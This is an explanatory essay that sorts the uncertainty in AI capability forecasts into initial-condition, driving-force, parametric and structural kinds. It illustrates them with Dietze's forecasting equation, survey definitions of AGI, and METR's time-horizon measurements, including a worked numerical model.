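# Sources and classification of uncertainty in AI capability forecasts

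## What an AI capability forecast contains, and four kinds of uncertainty in it

An AI capability forecast states what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, and how uncertain that prediction is. For example, a forecaster might give a one-in-three chance that by the end of a certain year the best system will complete half of the programming jobs that take a skilled person a month. Companies can use such forecasts to decide how many data centres to build, and governments can use them to decide how soon a rule has to be ready.

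Many forecasts begin with the inputs to a system. During training, developers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs on a large body of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). The other main input is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Better designs, cleaner data and better training recipes contribute to it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, if a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and methods have become four times as efficient since the base year, the effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the base-year methods would have needed that many operations for the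 same result.

To turn this into a capability forecast, a forecaster needs one curve and often two. When there are two, the first is a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size, data or compute. For a language model, prediction error measures how badly it guesses the next piece of a text. The usual formula is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error that more compute could still remove. Few people care about prediction error for its own sake, so the second curve converts it into a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A forecaster who uses only one curve goes straight from effective compute to the benchmark score.

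Benchmark scores in per cent cannot rise above 100%. Partly for that reason, some forecasters prefer the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They can also skip the inputs and extend past horizons using a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If the horizon is two hours today and the doubling time is six months, the extension gives eight hours a year from now. Both kinds of score depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and added training that testers use to draw out what a model can do, so two teams can get quite different scores from the same model.

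### One equation

Every link in that chain is uncertain, and the links are uncertain in different ways. An equation from another field helps to keep them apart. The ecologist Michael Dietze, in *Prediction in ecology* (2017), wrote down a general model for quantities whose next state depends partly on their present one, such as the size of an animal population or the number of people with an infection:

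Yₜ₊₁ = f(Yₜ, Xₜ | θ + α) + εₜ

Y is the state of the system, at time t and one step later. X is the set of outside drivers that act on it. The function f represents the modeller's current understanding of how the state and drivers produce the next state, and θ is its parameters. In ecology these are estimated from data and are not physical constants, so Dietze adds α, the amount by which a parameter at one site, or in one year or species, differs from its average. The last term, ε, is process error, the gap that would remain between the predicted next state and the true one even if the state, drivers and parameters were known exactly. It remains because f is only an approximation and some of what happens is random. Dietze keeps process error separate from observation error, which comes from measuring the system.

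In an AI capability forecast, Y could be the longest time horizon of any existing system, and X would contain spending, chip supply, electric power and policy. The parameters would include the exponent of a scaling law or the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and α would allow one developer's models to gain more from the same compute than another's.

An AI capability forecast therefore has four kinds of uncertainty. A family travelling to the coast faces the same four when it estimates its arrival time.

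Initial-condition uncertainty is uncertainty about the level of capability at the date the forecast starts from. In AI, the strongest system may be unreleased inside a company, or a published score may be too low because of poor elicitation. Weather forecasting is the textbook case. The atmosphere is unstable, so a small error about its present state grows rapidly. Dietze points out that this is the main reason meteorologists collect so many balloon, satellite and ground measurements every day. In a stable system the same error fades, and the other kinds of uncertainty eventually dominate.

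Driving-force uncertainty is not knowing how the outside inputs to a forecast will develop, such as traffic and roadworks for the family. For AI, the corresponding uncertainties are whether companies will keep raising their spending, whether utilities will connect enough power, and whether a government will restrict chip sales. Forecasting Y from X requires a forecast of X too, and that forecast usually becomes less accurate further into the future. Dietze concludes that the variable that best explains the past can be the wrong one to forecast with if nobody can foresee it.

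Parametric uncertainty is not knowing the right value of a constant in a model whose form one accepts. Suppose the family knows the distance and the traffic but has driven this car fully loaded only twice, so its estimate of the car's cruising speed is shaky. An AI forecaster has the same problem when estimating, from a modest number of comparable AI models, how many months it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed score to halve. Dietze treats parametric uncertainty as largely a question of sample size. It is worst for new arrivals such as invasive species and emerging diseases, and for models with more parameters than their data can support. It also behaves like a bias, because a wrong constant pushes the forecast in the same direction at every step and the errors do not average out.

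Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the model, meaning which variables matter and what curve links them. For example, a family might estimate its driving time by dividing distance by speed, forgetting that its electric car has to stop and charge. A better estimate of cruising speed would not fix that error. In AI, a straight line and a curve that flattens can fit the same past scores about equally well, yet give dates years apart for when systems will reach a higher score.

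Dietze's equation has no separate term for structural error. He includes it in process error, together with unexplained variation in the parameters and randomness, and adds that separating it out often requires several models side by side. It is still useful to treat structural error separately, and to keep the name process error for the variation left over when state, drivers, constants and form are all given, because a forecaster can do something about a wrong curve but very little about bad luck, such as the family hitting red lights or a large training run going badly.

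In the special case where Yₜ drops out of the equation, the model is an ordinary regression, and the forecast depends only on the drivers and parameters. Forecasters use this form when they predict capability directly from effective compute. The equation then has no initial-condition term, but doubt about present capability remains as uncertainty about the parameters, because the curve was fitted to the same questionable scores.

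### Where the sorting comes from

The four kinds predate Dietze's equation and come from work on acid rain. In the 1980s Joseph Alcamo and Jerzy Bartnicki, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, were studying a model that traced sulphur from the countries that emitted it to the places where it landed. European governments were to use such results in negotiations, so the two wanted to state how large the errors might be. Alcamo and Bartnicki (1985), in *An Approach to Uncertainty of a Long Range Air Pollutant Transport Model*, proposed an inventory with five classes: model structure, parameters, forcing functions, initial state and model operation. They published the inventory in a journal in *A Framework for Error Analysis of a Long-Range Transport Model* (Alcamo and Bartnicki, 1987). "Forcing functions" are the driving forces, such as emissions, wind and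 rain. "Model operation" covers errors in solving the equations and handling the data. In an AI forecast, these would include a spreadsheet mistake or a simulation with too few runs. Such errors can be serious, but checking the work removes them, which leaves the other four classes.

Alcamo and Bartnicki's classes of uncertainty form a hierarchy with model structure at the top, an arrangement that carries over well to AI forecasts. They argued that two different models would probably still differ in their uncertainty even if given the same inputs and parameter values. For AI, this means that how a quantity is classified depends on the model that uses it. The rate of algorithmic progress, for example, is a parameter if the forecaster holds it constant, and a driving force if the forecaster projects it year by year outside the model.

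The purpose of a model also changes what counts as uncertain. Someone reconstructing past sulphur deposition worries about poor emission records, while someone forecasting it worries about future emissions. Alcamo and Bartnicki noted that someone who only wants to compare the effects of different emission plans can leave future emissions out of the model's error. An AI forecast of the form "if a developer trains with this much compute, then..." likewise leaves out most of its driving-force uncertainty, so its range is narrower, but it answers a smaller question.

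In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) wanted a vocabulary for any model used to support policy decisions. They defined uncertainty broadly, as any departure from complete determinism, and described each case by its location, level and nature.

Location means where in the model the uncertainty arises, and Alcamo and Bartnicki's classes are all locations in this sense. Walker and colleagues listed the locations as context (what the modeller includes and leaves out), the model itself, its inputs, its parameters, and the outcome, where uncertainty from the other locations accumulates. They counted both "external driving forces" and data on the system's current state as inputs, so two of the four kinds, driving forces and initial conditions, fall into the same category. Guidance from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, separates the two, but only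 because it classes initial conditions as model parameters.

| Kind of uncertainty | Alcamo and Bartnicki | Walker and colleagues | PBL | Dietze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | Initial state | Inputs (data on the present system) | Model parameters | Current state, Y |
| Driving force | Forcing functions | Inputs (external driving forces) | Model inputs | Drivers, X |
| Parametric | Parameters | Parameters | Model parameters | Parameters, θ |
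| Structural | Model structure | Model structure | Model structure | Part of process error |

There is no agreed typology, as Walker and colleagues acknowledged before offering theirs. Walker, the lead author, did not keep to one list himself. In *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, his farewell lecture at Delft, Walker (2011) gave the locations as the outside world, the system model, its outcomes, and the weights that people attach to those outcomes. All of these schemes came from people who model air, water, forests and the policies that affect them. Applying the four kinds to AI capability forecasts takes them outside the fields they were made for, and the distinctions between them may not hold for systems that learn.

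### How deep the uncertainty goes, and whether research can reduce it

The level of uncertainty describes how much anyone knows. Under statistical uncertainty, people can describe the possible deviations with probabilities they have reason to trust. Walker gave an example from a fire-department project he worked on in New York. Using alarm records from 1967 to 1969, his team predicted that under 0.5% of the alarms from one street box in the Bronx would be for structural fires, compared with almost 32% from another box about three blocks away. In 1970 the two boxes produced about the same number of alarms, but the first had no structural fires and the second had 25. The method worked because the pattern of alarms held steady, and Walker added that it would have done badly if the pattern had been changing from year to year.

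Under scenario uncertainty, people can set out a range of outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to give any of them a probability. A scenario is a consistent description of how inputs might develop, and it can be useful without a probability. Recognised ignorance is a deeper uncertainty, in which people know that they don't know the relationships or the statistics. An AI forecast can contain all of these. The scatter of past models around a scaling law is statistical uncertainty. The future of export controls on chips is probably scenario uncertainty. The effect on capability of a training method that nobody has yet invented is closer to recognised ignorance.

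The nature of an uncertainty is whether it comes from a lack of knowledge or from variability inherent in the thing itself. Walker and colleagues explained the difference with a coin. We know that a fair coin comes up heads half the time but still cannot predict the next toss, which is inherent variability. If the coin is bent, we also don't know how often it comes up heads, though we could learn this by tossing it enough times. Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2007), in *Uncertainty in the environmental modelling process*, used the example of the flood that a river site should see once in a hundred years. Longer records and a better understanding of the river improve the estimate of the flood's size, but even perfect records could at most describe perfectly how the weather varies, without making it predictable.

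This distinction cuts across the four kinds. Uncertainty about how fast algorithms improved over the past five years comes from missing knowledge, and better data would reduce it. Uncertainty about whether someone will make a breakthrough next year comes at least partly from variability, and Walker and colleagues listed technological surprise among the sources of variability. They also admitted that it can be hard to tell which part of an uncertainty research could remove. Research sometimes increases uncertainty by exposing unsuspected complications.

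### The dispute over the scheme

Three years later, in the same journal, Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006) sharply criticised the scheme in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?* They objected that it took only the modeller's point of view and missed what happens before a model runs, when people turn a broad goal into something measurable, and afterwards, when they weigh the results. They also objected to the ordering of levels. They argued that certainty is a state of confidence, and a confident person can be wrong without suspecting it, so unrecognised ignorance does not belong at the opposite end of a scale from certainty. Their most practical complaint was that the scheme attached no method to any class, so a modeller could classify every uncertainty without getting any closer to calculating an error bar.

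Norton and colleagues also warned that inputs and parameters in a non-linear model can interact so strongly that no one can say how much of the total effect comes from each. Readers who see the kinds of uncertainty listed separately may assume that their effects simply add up, which Norton and colleagues thought was generally unwarranted.

In *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"*, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006) agreed on this last point that different uncertainties can amplify or dampen one another. They also granted that the broad definitions made the scheme hard to apply consistently. When experts had used it on the risks of genetically modified crops, their opinions varied widely, and it was difficult to tell real disagreement from different readings of the terms. The group defended the scheme for the more modest purpose of finding and naming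 uncertainties, which is a separate task from calculating how they pass through a model.

That defence seems fair but limited. Later work also supplied some of the missing methods. Refsgaard and colleagues reviewed 14 techniques and matched each to the sources and types of uncertainty it can handle. But the warning about interactions still applies, so sorting the uncertainty in an AI forecast into four groups does not justify estimating an error bar for each group and adding them.

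### Different work for each kind

Sorting uncertainties is useful mainly for deciding where to spend effort. For this reason, Walker and colleagues suggested asking at the start of a project whether better parameter estimates, a better model or better information on inputs would change the result most. Alcamo and Bartnicki had already worked this way, using two tests that could not replace each other. They compared the sulphur model with models of a different structure to see what it lost by assuming simple proportional relationships. To test the parameters, they ran the same model hundreds of times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

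Better measurement, through stronger elicitation, more tasks and access to unreleased systems, reduces initial-condition uncertainty in an AI forecast. To address driving-force uncertainty, forecasters can track inputs such as chip orders, power contracts and draft laws, and use scenarios where tracking is not enough. Parametric uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves it. The first few observations therefore reduce it the most, and Dietze recommends looking first at important parameters that nobody has yet measured well. He also derives from his equation a formula for a variance partition, which shows how much each source contributes to a forecast's total spread and so makes that choice less of a guess.

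More data of the same sort will not resolve structural uncertainty if the rival curves agree wherever there are data. The remedy is to test the rivals against each other, for example in a backtest, which means fitting a forecasting method to early data and scoring it on held-out later data. A modeller who suspects that the curve is too simple will want to add terms, but each new term adds a constant that must be estimated from the same data. Dietze, as well as Walker and colleagues, describes how, for a fixed amount of data, total uncertainty falls as a model grows more detailed, reaches a minimum and then rises again. Because data series in AI are commonly short, that minimum may well come at a low level of detail.

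## Fixing the target and sorting the uncertainties

A forecaster has to decide exactly what the forecast is about before sorting its uncertainties. Two people can agree about computing power, algorithms and the shape of every curve and still give dates decades apart, because one is thinking of a system that writes software and the other of a system that can also rewire a house. Better data on AI would not close that gap. Walker and colleagues call this context uncertainty and point out that an ambiguous framing can lead a modeller to answer the wrong question. The resulting spread in dates belongs to none of the four kinds of uncertainty, though it is easy to mistake for them when forecasts appear side by side.

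### Every task or every occupation

Forecasts can differ greatly depending on how the target is defined. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

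Automating all tasks and automating all occupations ought to be nearly the same event, since occupations consist largely of tasks, yet respondents expected the second to come later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had already considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers separately and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may have thought about physical work only when they read the word "occupation". Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although both questions asked them to consider only what would be feasible.

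That last mistake appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction. It describes the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's wording ruled out that requirement.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 put machines that could do every task 45 years away and full automation of labour 122 years away, a gap of 77 years. By 2022 the gap had grown to 104 years. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years apart, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek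 lázadói félnek* (2026).

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to the task and occupation questions into a single estimate, partly because people had quoted the task date far more often than the occupation date. Pooling makes it harder to quote only the more convenient date. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the pooled date describes neither event.

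Forecasts of an identically worded event can still differ with the question format. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents named the years by which they thought each event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues gave the formats equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate. A forecaster who works from compute and test scores avoids this problem, but still has to choose whether to forecast tasks or occupations.

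### The definitions behind current dates

Many current forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 from a panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026. Its definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes the bar as top human performance, which is higher than the 90th percentile.

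The 2050 date also assumes that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the panel put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without it, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the corresponding date is about 2057, midway between 2050 and 2065. This conversion is rough because medians taken across a panel need not be exactly consistent with each other.

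The dates on the forecasting website Metaculus are much earlier. In late July 2026, it listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To meet the weaker definition, a single system must be able to pass specified tests, and a confident, credible statement from its developers can be enough to settle the question. The stricter question comes from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). One of its criteria is a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to tell the system from a person. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives bettors on another site the same criteria.

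Part of the 18-year gap between October 2032 and 2050 therefore comes from different definitions of the target. Sarma and colleagues explain that forecasting sites need criteria someone can verify, which narrows the target, and that narrower targets are easier to reach. The Forecasting Research Institute also put its own question to superforecasters, people with strong records on other forecasting questions. Their median was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. That suggests the definition matters more than who answers, although the Metaculus crowd may differ from both groups. Sarma and colleagues also found substantial disagreement among people using the same definition, so better definitions would not remove all the disagreement.

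Under a loose enough definition of AGI, its arrival date is already in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is too small and self-selected to show what researchers in general believe, but the result does show how much the date can depend on the definition.

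### What a target has to fix

To avoid this kind of spread, a forecaster should state the task set, the success rate, the tools and spending allowed, whether unreleased models count, and what event has to happen by what date.

The task set can change a measured time horizon considerably. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on text-based tasks from many occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, reported a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The horizon was therefore longer on the text tasks, even though the models were older. Some of the difference may come from the marking, since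 a worker may accept an adequate text, while one bad line makes a program fail its test.

The success rate matters about as much. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% success, and tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. A headline that gives either number without its success rate could be wrong by a factor of five.

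The target should specify tools and spending because developers can often get better results by letting a model work for longer or try several times. If the forecaster sets no limit, a higher score may come mostly from a larger budget per task rather than a better model. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, caps spending at five times the cost of human labour.

A forecast's date also depends on whose models count, because a company can have a capability well before anyone else can use it. For individual tasks such as folding laundry, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. For its weaker question, Metaculus uses the date when the system is first publicly described, and the Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial product. One line of research could therefore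 meet these standards in three different years. Economic effects could come much later. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains followed the first use of electricity by two to four decades, though they add that software can spread much faster.

### A small model with numbers

A small model makes the four kinds easier to compare. It is an illustration and not a forecast, and its target is the 50% time horizon on software tasks of the best publicly available system, with a fixed set of tools and a fixed budget per task:

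log₂ H(t) = h₀ + s(c + a)t

H is the time horizon in hours, and t is the number of years since the start. The base-2 logarithm of H counts doublings from one hour, and h₀ is its value at the start. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, h₀ is 4, because 2⁴ = 16. Training compute doubles c times a year, and algorithmic efficiency doubles a times a year. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it doubles c + a times a year. The horizon doubles s times for each doubling of effective compute.

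Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, close to its recent pace. That is 2.32 doublings a year, so c = 2.32. If efficiency triples each year, which is a common estimate, then a = 1.58. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 2.79 times a year. Dividing 2.79 by the sum of c and a, which is 3.91 before rounding, gives s = 0.71. Each doubling of effective compute therefore makes the horizon about 64% longer.

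Starting at 16 hours, the horizon reaches about 111 hours after one year and a working month, about 167 hours, after roughly 15 months. If the target required 80% success and the fivefold difference METR measured stayed the same, h₀ would be about 2.4 lower and every date would be about ten months later.

The value of s comes from dividing by c + a, so overestimating a means underestimating s, and vice versa. Suppose efficiency actually doubled once a year, making a = 1. The same 131 days would then imply s = 0.84. The forecast would be identical as long as compute and efficiency kept growing at their old rates, and the error would show only once one of them changed pace. This is a simple case of the interaction that Norton and colleagues warned about, and it means that a forecaster should not vary a and s independently.

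### Sorting by what one would have to learn

Walker and colleagues separate inputs from parameters by the model's boundary. Inputs come from outside it, while parameters are constants that the modeller assumes will hold within the chosen context. This distinction works when the boundary is clear. A more practical test is to ask what one must learn to remove the uncertainty.

| Part of the model | What one would have to learn | Kind of uncertainty |
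|---|---|---|
| h₀ | How long a task today's best system can really complete | Initial-condition |
| c = 2.32 | How much computing power developers will put into training in the coming years | Driving-force |
| a = 1.58 | How fast efficiency has really been growing, if the rate is constant | Parametric |
| s = 0.71 | How much the horizon really grows per doubling of effective compute | Parametric |
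| The straight line | Whether s stays the same at longer horizons, and whether doubling compute has the same effect as doubling efficiency | Structural |

Some doubts do not fit in the table. If two people disagree about whether a program with one minor bug counts as finished, their disagreement is about how the target is defined, and they need to agree on a rule. A doubt that nothing learned beforehand could settle is process error. The equation has no term for process error, so real systems would scatter around its line even if every number in it were right.

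Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, sort the uncertainties in predictions about technology differently. In their example, a team imagines how people might use deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) in an election. If the team leaves social media out of its picture of society, the uncertainty is ontological. If it includes social media but misjudges how quickly false stories spread there, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. The uncertainty about whether a particular deepfake goes viral is partly aleatory, meaning it comes from inherent variability.

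Ontological uncertainty roughly matches structural uncertainty, and aleatory uncertainty roughly matches process error. But a forecaster who sorts this way would class much of the uncertainty about h₀, a and s as epistemic. That category is too broad for planning the work, because h₀ needs different work from a and s.

### Algorithmic progress and other hard cases

Algorithmic progress is the hardest part of the model to classify, because its category depends on where the forecaster draws the model's boundary. It is a parameter if its rate, a, stays constant, and a driving force if the forecaster projects it year by year from outside the model. A forecaster might prefer to project it because the past rate depended on how many researchers companies hired and how many experiments they could afford. The uncertainty is then mostly about future hiring and budgets.

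A modeller can also bring algorithmic progress inside the model by making a increase with H, on the assumption that more capable systems help to improve algorithms. The horizon then affects its own growth, so its logarithm may no longer follow a straight line. The modeller doesn't know the right equation for this loop, so the uncertainty is structural. Sarma and colleagues describe a model of this sort by Tom Davidson, in which one of the constants is how readily AI can replace human researchers. The modeller has to estimate that constant too, so bringing algorithmic progress inside the model adds both parametric and structural uncertainty.

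Experts disagree about whether such a loop would matter soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within a few years, progress like that from 2018 to 2024 could take only two years. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Even 8% seems too high for a forecaster to be certain that *a* is constant.

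The same doubt can appear in three places, so it is easy to count twice. For example, a forecaster might give a wide range because research budgets may shrink, and then add a separate scenario in which they do. Inputs can also overlap. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, funding, growth in training data, progress in algorithms, or the decline in the cost of computing. But funding pays for researchers, and researchers produce algorithms, so a model that treated all five as independent would count some of the same progress more than once. To avoid double counting, the forecaster should decide where each doubt belongs, write it down and keep to it.

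The starting level can also change category. It is an initial condition if the forecaster tests today's best system, but a fitted constant if the forecaster reads it off a line through several years of scores. The choice affects the forecast whenever the newest system is off the trend. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was nearly five hours, which Sarma and colleagues note was above the trend. A forecaster who starts from that measurement would include the gap above the trend in all later predictions, whereas one who starts from the fitted line would treat the gap as chance.

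It is hard to tell when s should no longer be treated as a constant. The horizon might gain less from each doubling of effective compute as tasks get longer, perhaps because long projects give a system more chances to make a mistake it cannot undo. This uncertainty is structural, so widening the range around 0.71 would misclassify it as uncertainty about the value of a constant. The error from a wrong constant would be visible from the first month, while the error from treating a declining s as constant might stay hidden for a year or two, until tasks grew long enough.

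## Measuring where capability stands at the start

The small model starts from h₀ = 4, a time horizon of 16 hours. Testers infer that number from hundreds of passes and failures, and errors in that estimate become the forecast's initial-condition uncertainty.

### How METR gets a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which begins with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. In a 56-minute task, the person has to write a program that converts data from one format to another without being told the conversion rules. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR's current suite, Time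 Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.

Next, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours. Timing the original suite took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Where METR had no successful time, a researcher estimated the length.

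The AI system then attempts the same tasks. A language model only produces text, so METR runs it inside a scaffold (or harness), a program that lets it run commands, see the results and continue. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first adjust this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then run the system six times on each of the other tasks. They score each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the system passes if it reaches a level that represents human performance.

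METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. h and β are fitted separately for each AI system. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% imply a β of about 0.85. On the same curve, that system has a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 36% chance on a 32-hour task.

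Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size. A family of four tasks therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

The interval around h comes from resampling. A computer draws task families at random and puts each one back before the next draw, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval, which shows roughly how much the horizon would have changed if METR had collected different tasks of the same kind. Resampling cannot reveal an error that every draw shares, such as a tendency to overestimate how long the hardest tasks take people.

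### Near the top of the scale

METR tested the early Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In the small model, that interval corresponds to h₀ values from 3.1 to 5.8.

The interval is so wide because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks that it passes and many that it fails. With so few long tasks, a single lucky pass can move the upper end of the curve far. METR therefore gives no precise estimates above 16 hours and considers measurements in that range too weak to extrapolate from. This is another reason to treat the small model's dates as an illustration.

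The same thing had happened a few weeks earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was too high.

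Uncertainty about current capability matters to anyone who has already made a forecast. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra started from a best measured horizon of about five hours and gave 24 hours as her median for the end of the year. By early March, she considered that forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). Measurement was still difficult in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed METR's tests of public models. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

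### From hours to dates

The small model shows what such an error does to a forecast. Solving it for the time t at which the horizon reaches a target of T hours gives:

t = (log₂ T − h₀) / g

where g = s(c + a), or 2.79 doublings a year. The target and the starting level are separate terms, so an error of one doubling in h₀ shifts the date by 1/g, or 131 days, for every target. An error in g works differently. If growth is really 10% slower, every wait is 11% longer, which matters little for a target one year away and a lot for one ten years away.

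For example, in the small model, reaching a one-month horizon takes 443 days from a start of 16 hours, 563 days from 8.5 hours (the bottom of the Mythos interval) and 210 days from 55 hours (the top). The uncertainty in one measurement therefore spreads the forecast date over almost a year. That spread stays fixed only while growth is steady, and it could widen if better systems speed up AI research.

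Some errors in the starting level also cancel out. Kwa and colleagues point out that errors are highly correlated between models, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so they trust the slope of the trend more than the level of any one model. A bias that multiplies every reading by the same factor does not make a forecast of METR's future measurements on the same suite less accurate, but it fully carries over into the predicted date when the forecast is about work outside the suite.

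### Too few tasks

If a system attempts n independent tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error of that share due to sampling is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, this is 3.3 percentage points with 228 tasks and 22 points with five. Since a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, a test of five tasks can barely distinguish a system that passes a tenth of such work from one that passes nine-tenths.

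Running the same tasks more often helps surprisingly little. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passes the mixed third half the time. With K attempts at each task, the variance of its average score is then

(1/6 + 1/(12K)) / n

With one attempt per task, differences between tasks account for two-thirds of the variance in the average score, and luck within each task accounts for the rest. Making six attempts at each task instead of one therefore reduces the standard error by only 15%, and unlimited attempts would reduce it by 18%. Adding new tasks helps much more. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate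 to 2.3 times.

The choice of curve adds to the error. Under the logistic formula, a strong system should almost never fail a very short task. If it does fail one, the whole fitted curve flattens, and a flatter curve tends to cross the 50% line at a longer task length. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March by altering the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one.

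The same analysis tested eleven alternative fitting methods, and the reasonable ones gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every system best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and it put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. Most alternatives lowered the recent estimates but stayed within the published intervals. The choice of tasks therefore probably matters more than the choice of curve.

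### How long is a 16-hour task?

People have completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. The lengths of the others are estimates. METR's March analysis found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't average out at the top of the scale, because METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest listed times. Correcting for this noise cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and the analyst could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

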